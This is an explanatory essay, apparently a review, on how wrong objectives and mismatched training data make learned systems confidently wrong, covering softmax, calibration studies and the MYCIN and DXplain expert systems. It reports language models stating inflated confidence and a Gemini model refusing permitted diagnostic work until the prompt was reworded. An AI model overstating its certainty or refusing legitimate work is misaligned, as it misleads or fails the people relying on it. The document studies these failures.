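# How wrong objectives and mismatched training data make learned systems confidently wrong

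## Why a trained system answers every question

Machine learning builds computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their instructions. These programs now read medical scans, rank patients for extra care, write software and hold conversations. Most of them will usually return an answer even when the input is unlike anything in their training data, or when their training goal never captured the question, and that answer has the same format and tone as their good ones. A *confident error* is a wrong or useless output that carries no usable sign of doubt.

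*Abstention* means declining to answer, by printing "I don't know", returning nothing or passing the case to a person. Expert systems, which are older programs that apply hand-written rules, sometimes return nothing when no rule fits the case. Because of how training works, a trained system always gives an answer unless someone adds a way for it to abstain.

### Fitting a function to examples

A trained system is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The function multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer in a neural network, and outputs other numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which people write down the steps. In training, an algorithm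 adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

The *objective* determines what counts as a mistake. It is the quantity that training pushes the system to improve, such as a loss to lower or a reward to raise. The usual training procedure is gradient descent. At each step, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on the training examples, then adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. The result therefore depends on three things, which the review *Machine Learning* (2025) lists as the family of functions available, the loss, and the distribution of the data.

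Nothing in training marks which inputs the finished function is fit to handle. A chest X-ray reader will process a holiday photograph, resized to the right number of pixels, just as it would a chest X-ray. Accepting new inputs is useful, since a spam filter that worked only on emails from its training set would be useless. But training shapes the outputs at and around the examples, and elsewhere the output is whatever the fitted formula gives. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose controller turns camera images into voltages. If the camera meets a scene brighter than any in training, the controller still sends a voltage, which may be extreme.

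### Softmax, or why some class must win

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one score per class, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

probability of class k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

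The results are all positive and always add up to one. Here is the arithmetic for three classes.

| Scores | e to the power of each | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 7.39, 2.72, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 22,026, 148, 1 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 |
| −98, −99, −100 | all below 10⁻⁴² | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

The scores in the second row are five times those in the first. This turns a mild preference into near-certainty, even though the order of the classes is the same and there is no new evidence. The scores in the third row are each 100 lower than those in the first, but the probabilities are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So if very low scores for every class were a sign that an input resembled none of them, the probabilities would not show it.

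A model's class probabilities must sum to one, so it has no "none of the above" option and assigns even a bizarre input to the nearest class. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes this as a closed-world assumption. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that the last step takes the class with the highest probability, however close the runner-up.

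Training also favors wider gaps between the scores. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. If the first class is correct, the scores (2, 1, 0) give a loss of 0.41, while the scores (10, 5, 0) give a loss of only 0.007. If the third class is correct, the losses are 2.4 and 10.0, respectively. Confident errors therefore increase the loss heavily, but only on inputs in the training data.

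A classifier can answer "none of these" only if someone adds that option. In open-set recognition, the branch of image classification where test images may come from classes absent in training, this is usually done with a threshold. *SmoothOperator* (2026) uses a typical rule, which computes a score for the input, names the best class if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise prints "unknown". The rule works only if inputs from unfamiliar classes score below the threshold.

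Language models also end in a softmax, but its classes are the possible next words (or pieces of words), so a model can produce "I don't know" as a sequence of them. Whether it does depends on its training and on the text it is given. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) recounts an early demonstration with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When asked which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, GPT-3 replied with a circular sentence, as if the question were an ordinary one. Including a few examples of sensible replies to nonsense in the prompt fixed that case and some others, but GPT-3 still answered many nonsense questions with nonsense.

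### Certainty far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network can be highly confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. These networks are built from ordinary weighted sums and ReLUs, which are functions that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, the outermost of which extend forever. Within each region, every score is a straight-line function of the input.

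Multiplying all the numbers in almost any input by a growing factor α eventually moves it into a region it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and convex. From there on, each score is α times a constant, plus another constant. The gaps between scores then grow linearly with α, as in the second row of the table, where the factor was five. The top probability therefore climbs towards 1, even though no training example is near the input.

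The theorem requires that the network be piecewise linear throughout and that no two classes have identical weights within a region, because then the gap between their scores would not grow. Ordinary trained networks almost never violate the second condition. The more serious restriction is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly cover images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the construction by experiment, multiplying pictures of random noise by a constant until the classifier reported 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on colour images. When they clipped the results to the valid brightness range, the classifiers still reported confidence above 95% on more than 98% of the pictures.

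The theorem rules out two obvious remedies. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant before the softmax, only makes confidence rise more slowly as inputs move away from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because confidence is highest far from that data. Not all classifiers have this flaw. Hein and colleagues also showed that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, spreads its probability almost evenly among the classes for inputs far from those examples.

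*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces the single value of each weight with a spread of plausible values and averages over them. It proves that, for two classes, confidence far from the training data then levels off below 1, even if only the last layer is treated this way. That level can still be too high, so a follow-up by the same researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), adds a component that makes the model maximally uncertain far from the training data. Merely training several ReLU networks and comparing them does not solve the problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that the usual measures of uncertainty built on such groups also settle to fixed values as inputs become extreme.

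Another repair is to add a "none" class. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, made this class's score depend on the squares of the network's internal features, so that it outgrows every other score and provably wins far from the data. They also pointed out that the theorem does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. Ziomek and colleagues proved a related result for infinitely wide networks, where a single such step keeps the output bounded however distant the input. Since the transformers behind current language models use this kind of normalisation, the original theorem has little bearing on them. A network with bounded scores can still be very confident, though, since a gap of five between scores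 was enough for a confidence of 0.993 in the table above. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that such results do not automatically extend to networks that use smoother functions than ReLU, although a network they tested with one popular choice, GELU, also diverged on both sides of its data.

The most important qualification is that, on more realistic inputs, classifiers often become less confident as the inputs grow stranger. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, rotation or a change from photographs to sketches. The further the inputs shifted, the more predictions tended to drift towards one constant output, the best guess a system could make without using its input. For a classifier, that output is a set of probabilities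 matching the class frequencies in the training data, which usually means very low confidence in any one class. They attribute this to strange inputs producing weaker signals in the network's later layers, so that the fixed constants inside the network dominate the result. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

These findings don't contradict the theorem, because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues scaled inputs up without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues altered their content and mostly left the scale alone. The 2018 paper by Hein and colleagues also reports lower confidence on unfamiliar content. Its digit classifier had an average top confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing, 0.49 on grey photographs and 0.46 on noise.

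The letters are the worrying case because they look like digits, a careless user might feed them to a digit reader, and every answer about them is wrong. One way to measure how well confidence separates the two groups is the *AUROC*, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For digits against letters it was 0.88, so a confidence threshold would catch some of the letters and miss many others. Near misses like these probably do more harm in practice than inputs at infinity, although inputs at infinity allow a cleaner theorem.

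### Three meanings of "confident"

So far "confidence" has meant a probability inside the system. With chat models the word has two more meanings, and they come apart.

The internal probability is what softmax assigns to the answer. In a language model it is a probability of words, so it can be low merely because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. Stated confidence is what the system reports when someone asks for it, as in "I am 90% sure". *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares these two measures and finds that the method of comparison can change which one looks more reliable, even for the same answers. Confidence also shows in tone, which *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores as assertiveness, from 0 for hesitant language to 1 for language that leaves no room for doubt. Its results suggest that hedging words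 are a poor guide to internal confidence, because the confidence behind a given phrase shifts from one dataset to another and the confidence levels behind different phrases overlap heavily.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 open models. Averaged over whole tasks, the two were moderately correlated, at 0.48. Question by question, the average correlation was very weak, at 0.135, and this is the figure that matters to a person deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

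Any of these numbers can be judged by its *calibration*, which is how closely the probability given for answers matches how often they are right. When a calibrated system gives answers at 80%, about 80% of them are right. A common measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 0.19 for the stated confidence of base models, which have learned only to predict the next word of text, and 0.29 for models trained further to follow instructions. Calibration also varies by language. On an exam in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured an error of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for internal probability, while in English the two were about equal.

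Newer and stronger models still have this problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better, although two of them beat the human tester.

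Badly calibrated forecasts can still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 problems (10.3%). Solving nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the forecasts implied about 54, and a flat forecast of 50% on every problem would have scored better. Although useless as probabilities, the ratings were quite useful for deciding which problems to try first. They had an AUROC of 0.71, and the model solved three of the eight problems with a stated chance in the eighties, compared with two of the 42 in the fifties. Some of the overconfidence may come from the study's design, because selecting only problems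 with high self-ratings favors overestimates.

### Two causes and a test for telling them apart

Confident errors have many specific causes, but misspecified objectives and data mismatches recur. A *misspecified objective* is one on which a system can score well while failing to do what its users want. It usually relies on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, such as approval in place of correctness. A *data mismatch* is a difference between the training data and the *deployed task*, which is the job the system actually does with the inputs it receives. The difference can be in the inputs, in what the labels record, or in cases missing from the training data.

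We can tell whether the objective or the training data caused an error by asking which change would have fixed it: using the right objective on the same data, or using the same objective on data from the deployed task.

The digit reader prints 8 when it is shown a letter B. This is a data mismatch, because adding labelled letters to the training set, without changing the loss, should mostly remove the error. An experiment by Hein and colleagues shows how much the choice of training data matters. They trained the network to spread its probability evenly on pictures of noise. Its confidence on noise fell from 0.46 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, but its confidence on letters fell only from 0.82 to 0.75.

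Suppose instead that the digit reader is given a smudged digit that is 55% likely to be a 4 and 45% likely to be a 9, and that its training set was full of such smudges. It prints 4, and the user sees no sign of doubt. Training on more smudges won't help, but a different objective would. Kang and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. A system trained on the same pictures that learned this reward well would therefore decline to answer at 55%.

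A better objective can also reduce the effects of a data mismatch, though it does not remove the mismatch. Kang and colleagues chose that reward because a system that ignores its input does best under it by abstaining. A system that drifts towards a constant output on strange inputs therefore drifts towards abstention. This worked well in their experiments.

AI safety researchers often divide these failures differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, groups flawed rewards and flawed training data together as specification faults. It separates them from cases where the training data fit several goals equally well and the system learned an unintended one. Shah, Varma and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even when the specification is correct. For judging past failures, dividing them by repair is more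 useful because it identifies what someone could have changed. Under that division, if two rules fit a system's training examples and it learned the wrong one, the failure counts as a data mismatch if examples from the deployed task would have told the rules apart.

Sometimes neither repair would have worked, because the system may have lacked the ability to answer or the question may have had no findable answer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a lack of ability from the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The conjecture study includes both inability and questions without findable answers. Seventy-five of the 100 problems stayed open after the model's attempts, and five turned out to have no clear true-or-false statement faithful to their source. It would be unfair to blame the objective or the data when a model fails to prove what no mathematician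 has proved. The test applies separately to the inflated forecasts, because a system can fail to answer for one reason and fail to express doubt for another.

Labels, the recorded right answers in a training set, blur the boundary between a wrong objective and mismatched data, because they are part of the data and also what the loss rewards the system for matching. *Alignment of Language Agents* puts both faulty labels and faulty rewards under data. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a skin cancer tool that learns from biopsy results. The biopsies may be reliable and the records representative of medical practice. But Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so early cancers in these patients may be scarce in the records, and a tool that matches its labels perfectly can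 still fail to identify who has cancer, which is what doctors want to know. Tal argues that better record-keeping would not fix this, because the wanted label is what a patient's diagnosis would have been under equally good care, which no hospital has on record. A team that found a closer substitute for that label would change both its data and its objective, so the answer to both halves of the test would be yes.

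## MYCIN and DXplain: when rule-based systems stay silent

An expert system has no training set or loss because people write its rules by hand, and it doesn't have to pick an answer for every case. The best-documented example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis, an infection around the brain. MYCIN asked a doctor 50 or 60 questions at a computer terminal, worked out which organisms might be responsible, and recommended antibiotics. It declined some inputs, but it also gave at least one piece of advice that would probably have left a patient dead.

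### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of 450 rules and about 1,000 facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), the last chapter of a book on the project by Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan. Each rule pairs some conditions with a conclusion. Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) gives rule 543 as an example. The rule applies if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, which can weaken the immune system. It concludes that there is evidence for three bacteria: *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

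The program works through its rules from conclusion to condition, a method called backward chaining. It starts from a goal, such as finding the organism behind a case of meningitis, and collects the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal. The conditions of those rules become new goals, and so on down, until the program reaches facts that only the doctor can supply. In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, MYCIN asked whether the patient, J. Smith, was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY three times, and each time MYCIN printed the next rule in the chain:

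- A patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- A patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 543, which needs to know about corticosteroids.

The doctor then answered no, and rule 543 dropped out.

The numbers in rule 543 are certainty factors. A certainty factor measures how much more strongly an expert believes a conclusion after learning that the rule's conditions hold. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis h, *Major Lessons from This Work* gives this approximation in terms of probability, where e is the evidence:

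certainty factor ≈ (P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

A factor of 0.4 therefore closes 40% of the gap between the earlier belief and certainty, so a belief of 0.5 would rise to 0.7. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, the second works on whatever doubt the first has left:

combined factor = a + b × (1 − a)

If one rule supports a conclusion with certainty 0.6 and another supports it with certainty 0.5, the first leaves 0.4 of doubt and the second removes half of that, so the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference.

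That 0.8 is not an 80% chance, and there is no reason to expect it to be calibrated. Buchanan and Shortliffe concede in their chapter that the attempt to derive certainty factors from probability theory was flawed. They add that the factors also reflected the risk of leaving an organism untreated, so a high factor could mean that an infection was likely or only that it was dangerous. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later favoured belief networks, which link evidence to conclusions in a similar way but are grounded in probability theory.

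The formula also goes wrong when two rules draw on overlapping evidence. A fever and a high white cell count both point to a severe infection, and MYCIN had no way to avoid counting such signs twice. The developers wanted some overlap, so that one missing test would not leave the program without an answer, and they tried to allow for it when they set the factors. If they misjudged the overlap, weak evidence could add up to near-certainty. For example, 21 rules with a factor of 0.2 each bring the certainty of a conclusion to 0.99.

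At the other end of the scale, MYCIN ignored evidence that did not exceed 0.2. If the first condition of a rule fell short, the program skipped the remaining conditions and the questions that went with them. The developers admit the number was arbitrary. They wanted to shorten interviews and keep MYCIN from treating for nearly every disease, since a sick patient shows a little evidence for almost all of them. Two rules that each support *Streptococcus* at 0.1 combine to 0.19, so *Streptococcus* stays off the list of suspected organisms. A third rule of the same strength would raise the total to 0.27 and put it on the list.

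### Three routes to silence

If no rule about the cause matched, MYCIN named no organism and so had none to treat. A rule whose conditions failed added nothing to any total. J. Smith had not received steroids, so rule 543, which might have added 0.4 for *E. coli*, did not apply, but this did not count as evidence against *E. coli* either.

The threshold could stop MYCIN from giving an answer even when some rules matched. Each organism has its own total, and these totals, unlike the outputs of a softmax layer, do not have to add up to one. An unusual case can therefore leave every organism below 0.2.

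MYCIN stopped even earlier when it did not recognise the input. It accepted single words and stock phrases from a fixed vocabulary. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, a lecture from the early 1980s, the computer scientist John McCarthy said that MYCIN was "very stubborn about new bacteria" and replied "unrecognized response".

That reply is a good abstention because the doctor sees it at once and can't mistake it for advice. When an organism misses the threshold, however, MYCIN still prints a list of suspects and a prescription, and the list looks the same whether the missing organism had evidence of 0.19 or none. The doctor could at least question MYCIN afterward. After the J. Smith consultation, the doctor asked whether it had considered steroids, and MYCIN printed the condition of rule 543 that had failed, the rule that had settled the matter, and question 23, which the result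 depended on. If the doctor had answered question 23 carelessly, the doctor could have used this record to find the mistake. Most neural networks provide no comparable record, although some trained models can also be read, including one that predicted deaths from pneumonia.

### Cholera and tetracycline

Rule-based systems don't always stay silent when they lack knowledge, though people sometimes credit them with doing so. McCarthy gives a counterexample. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably have killed the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely have died long before the course ended.

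None of the conditions that would have kept MYCIN silent applied here. It recognised the bacterium, had rules that led to a treatment, and had strong enough evidence to act on, but it had no representation of the danger. McCarthy lists what the program could hold information about, including bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. Illness and death were not on the list, and MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient. Its rules matched drugs to the organisms they work against. In most of its intended cases this is a good proxy for saving the patient, but in cholera a drug can work against the bacterium without saving the patient. This flaw is close to a misspecified objective, although MYCIN was not a trained system.

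MYCIN therefore stopped when given a name it did not recognise, but continued when a known name appeared in a situation its developers had not planned for. Its refusals reflected the limits of its vocabulary, and its competence was considerably narrower. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe this as a general weakness of systems that, like MYCIN, store specialised knowledge for a single task. The rules in such systems often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain. They call MYCIN "shallow" because most of its chains of reasoning were short, and add that it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments produce cures. A human expert, as Clancey points out, can break a rule in an unusual case by reasoning about why it exists, but MYCIN did not store the reasons for its rules.

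McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that he told MYCIN that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted this despite its input checks. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but the developers had added it to avoid foolish questions about pregnancy. Someone has to think of each such check in advance, and nobody had written the corresponding one for the site of a culture.

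How much this matters depends on the doctor. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted would have accepted MYCIN in practice if someone kept its knowledge current, while others thought it fit only for experiments because it could not detect its own limits. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of taking users for idiots, since a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how. He allowed, though, that even this narrow field might require the program to have some common sense. His defence of MYCIN works for a physician who already knows about cholera and so needs the advice least.

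### When silence means "no"

A program's silence can be an error if someone, or another part of the program, treats it as an answer. Many databases and rule-based programs are designed to treat it as one. Under the closed-world assumption, they count any statement they cannot find or derive as false. McCarthy gives the example of a database that lists birds and airplanes as able to fly and has no entry for camels, which leads to the conclusion that camels cannot fly. This convention saves a lot of space because nobody has to list everything that doesn't fly. If camels turned out to fly, adding an entry would correct the conclusion.

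The assumption is safe when the records are complete. An airline records every booking, so if it has no record of one, it can conclude there isn't one. A pharmacy program that finds no penicillin allergy on file can't safely conclude that the patient isn't allergic, because nobody may have asked. If it does, it can be confidently wrong, and it gives the same output as it would for a patient who has tested negative.

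MYCIN handled individual missing facts better than this, because it could proceed when a doctor did not know an answer. Its list of diagnoses was more of a problem. The program compared each case with 120 organisms, and *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends the method only for problems that fit in a "closed world", with a bounded vocabulary that covers everything relevant. In medicine, the relevant vocabulary grew. Researchers came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished. A doctor who typed its name would have seen the "unrecognized response" message, but one who did not suspect it would have received no warning, and MYCIN might well have found enough evidence to name a different organism instead.

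### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN performed very well on cases within its scope. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten patients with meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every patient from a written summary. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription.

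Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. At least five of the eight raters approved MYCIN's choice in seven of the ten cases, as many as for the treatment actually given and more than for any Stanford specialist. MYCIN and four other prescribers covered every treatable organism, while the student missed three.

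The test had only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best specialist by just two ratings out of 80. All the scores were low, partly because experts disagree so much about meningitis. In one of MYCIN's three failures, it prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the eight raters had, but the other four wanted a second drug as well. Still, MYCIN performed about as well as the Stanford faculty in a blinded test, which shows real expertise.

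The trial's design left abstention almost untested. Every patient had meningitis, which the developers had just extended the program to cover, so the trial contained no equivalent of the cholera case. In all three failures, MYCIN definitely prescribed penicillin when at least half of the raters wanted a combination of two drugs. Nothing in the published account suggests that it flagged those cases as uncertain.

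### DXplain and two language models

MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, but DXplain, a later, related system, is still in use. Massachusetts General Hospital has developed it since the 1980s to suggest diagnoses across general medicine. It covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 clinical findings, with hundreds of thousands of data points relating the two.

DXplain ranks diseases by how well they account for all the findings together, instead of requiring the conditions of an if-then rule to hold. It does this with what its makers call quasiprobabilistic algorithms. A finding can raise or lower a disease in the ranking. When vague findings such as fever and chills support many diseases about equally, common diseases rank above rare ones. This approach suits real patients, who rarely match a textbook description on every point. It also leaves few cases in which the system gives no answer,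 because some disease always ranks first, however weak the evidence for it.

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. Three academic medical centres had written up the cases more than 20 years earlier. As far as the researchers could tell, the cases had never been published, so they are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. The researchers gave the two models the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain accepts only terms from its own dictionary, so three physicians marked the findings in each case and two members of the research team translated them into those terms. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was among a system's 25, and how often it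 was among the first five. DXplain's figures are for the version that received all the findings.

| System | Listed, no laboratory data | Listed, with laboratory data | In first five, no laboratory data | In first five, with laboratory data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 (56%) | 26 (72%) | 10 (28%) | 14 (39%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 (42%) | 23 (64%) | 7 (19%) | 13 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 (39%) | 21 (58%) | 10 (28%) | 8 (22%) |

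DXplain matched or outscored both language models in every column, but none of the differences were statistically significant. The test also somewhat favoured DXplain. Its own developers ran the study, and physicians separated the findings from the prose before DXplain received them, while the language models had to do this themselves. The researchers queried both language models in March 2024, and much newer ones have appeared since. The results suggest that a system built over four decades and two general-purpose chatbots performed about equally well.

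When DXplain missed the diagnosis, it still returned a ranked list, and so did the language models. Across all versions of the input, the correct diagnosis never made DXplain's top 25 in nine cases. Its knowledge base contained every one of the 36 diagnoses, so these were not diseases it had never heard of. Feldman and colleagues traced the misses to several causes:

- In several cases the findings were vague and the disease was rare, so common diseases filled the list.
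- The profile of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of blood proteins, lacked an abnormal protein that the patient had.
- In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, the patient had been in pain for three weeks. DXplain gave too much weight to this as evidence against the diagnosis.
- A patient with bleeding around the brain had none of the classic signs, and the notes reported that a scan showed no bleeding.

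The last miss is forgivable, since the same notes would have misled most doctors. The cryoglobulinaemia and aortic dissection errors came from a missing fact and a wrong association. Data mismatch causes the same kinds of error in trained systems, but here a person had introduced them by hand. They are also much easier to repair than a trained system's errors, because DXplain shows which findings support each diagnosis and its developers could find and correct the faulty entry.

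A list of 25 diagnoses shows uncertainty about which one is right, but it doesn't indicate that all 25 may be wrong, which is the more dangerous possibility for a doctor. The only refusal in the study came from Gemini, which stopped about halfway through its cases and replied that it was only a language model and could not provide a response. When the researchers changed the opening of the prompt to ask for its best effort "as a language model", it complied. Because the refusal disappeared with a change of wording, it is poor evidence that Gemini had detected a hard case.

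### Newer language models

Later models have more medical knowledge, but they may still commit to a diagnosis too early. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from a medical manual, revealing each case in stages, as happens in a clinic. Once the models had all the information, they named the correct diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary by the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham. But when they had to list every diagnosis worth considering at the start of a case, known as the differential diagnosis, their failure rate often exceeded 80%.

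Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians keep several possibilities open while language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". That would be a clear case of confident error, but the failure rate alone does not establish it. An answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model failed whether it found five of six diagnoses or none. It also failed if it listed one too many, which is the opposite of premature collapse. The gap is much smaller on the paper's other measure of accuracy, where differential diagnosis scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search, and the cases were public, so the models may have seen them in training.

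Another study from the same month suggests the opposite. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate a language model's suggestions for 76 emergency patients without knowing their source, according to the medical news service epocrates. At triage, when information was scarcest, the model gave the correct diagnosis or came close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians. The two studies are compatible if models are good at including the right diagnosis early on but bad at producing the exact list in an answer key. The first ability matters more for an emergency patient. Neither set of figures shows how often a model should have said that it could not yet tell.

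### What silence costs

A rule-based system avoids confident errors most reliably by covering very little. MYCIN covered only blood infections and meningitis, and even there its developers judged its knowledge too narrow to be worth a doctor's time. They planned a trial on hospital wards but never ran it. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes this to the expense of suitable computers, the long interviews and the gaps in MYCIN's knowledge. Doctors with a puzzling patient preferred to telephone a specialist. A language model will discuss any patient in ordinary prose, without a dictionary to search or a questionnaire to complete, and this breadth is a large part of its appeal.

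Rules also go out of date, and people have to revise them by hand. Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success to its up-to-date knowledge. In one case, it recommended the best treatment, which had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Yet the team had largely stopped developing MYCIN's medical knowledge by 1977 and retired it in 1978, a year before the evaluation appeared in print. Buchanan, in a later survey also called *Expert Systems*, described that knowledge as dated. Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify. The rules did not include the reasons for their conditions or the order of those conditions.

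Rule-based systems could give excellent results when an organisation paid for their upkeep. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1, later XCON, to check that customers' computer orders contained all the parts they needed. Bobrow and colleagues report that it grew from 700 rules to about 3,500 and took more than 50 person-years of work after the first prototype. Slightly under 40% of the added rules made major refinements to what the system already covered, and about 35% dealt with new types of computer. XCON handled over 97% of orders for one line of machines and reportedly repaid its development cost every few months. But XCON's world was nearly closed, because the company made the computers and could list every part, while a hospital has no list of everything that can go wrong with a patient.

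Feldman and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of system. At least one of the language models listed the correct diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, so the three systems together found it in 33 of 36. The doctor would have a longer list to read, potentially 75 entries before duplicates are removed, and would still have to decide which diagnoses to believe. The researchers also propose using language models to find errors in DXplain's knowledge base and to translate doctors' notes into its vocabulary, which went well in preliminary work. Translation would remove much of the labour that made expert systems tedious to use, but DXplain's input would then depend on a trained system, which rarely replies "unrecognized response".

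## Pneumonia records and COVID-19 X-rays: data that fitted a different task

Hospital records show how patients fared under the care they received. A system trained on them can predict those outcomes accurately and still give dangerous advice about who needs care. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh found this flaw in their pneumonia models before using them on patients. In 2020, many teams trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but they took the images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. In both cases the objectives were reasonable, but the data did not match the intended task.

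### Choosing which pneumonia patients to send home

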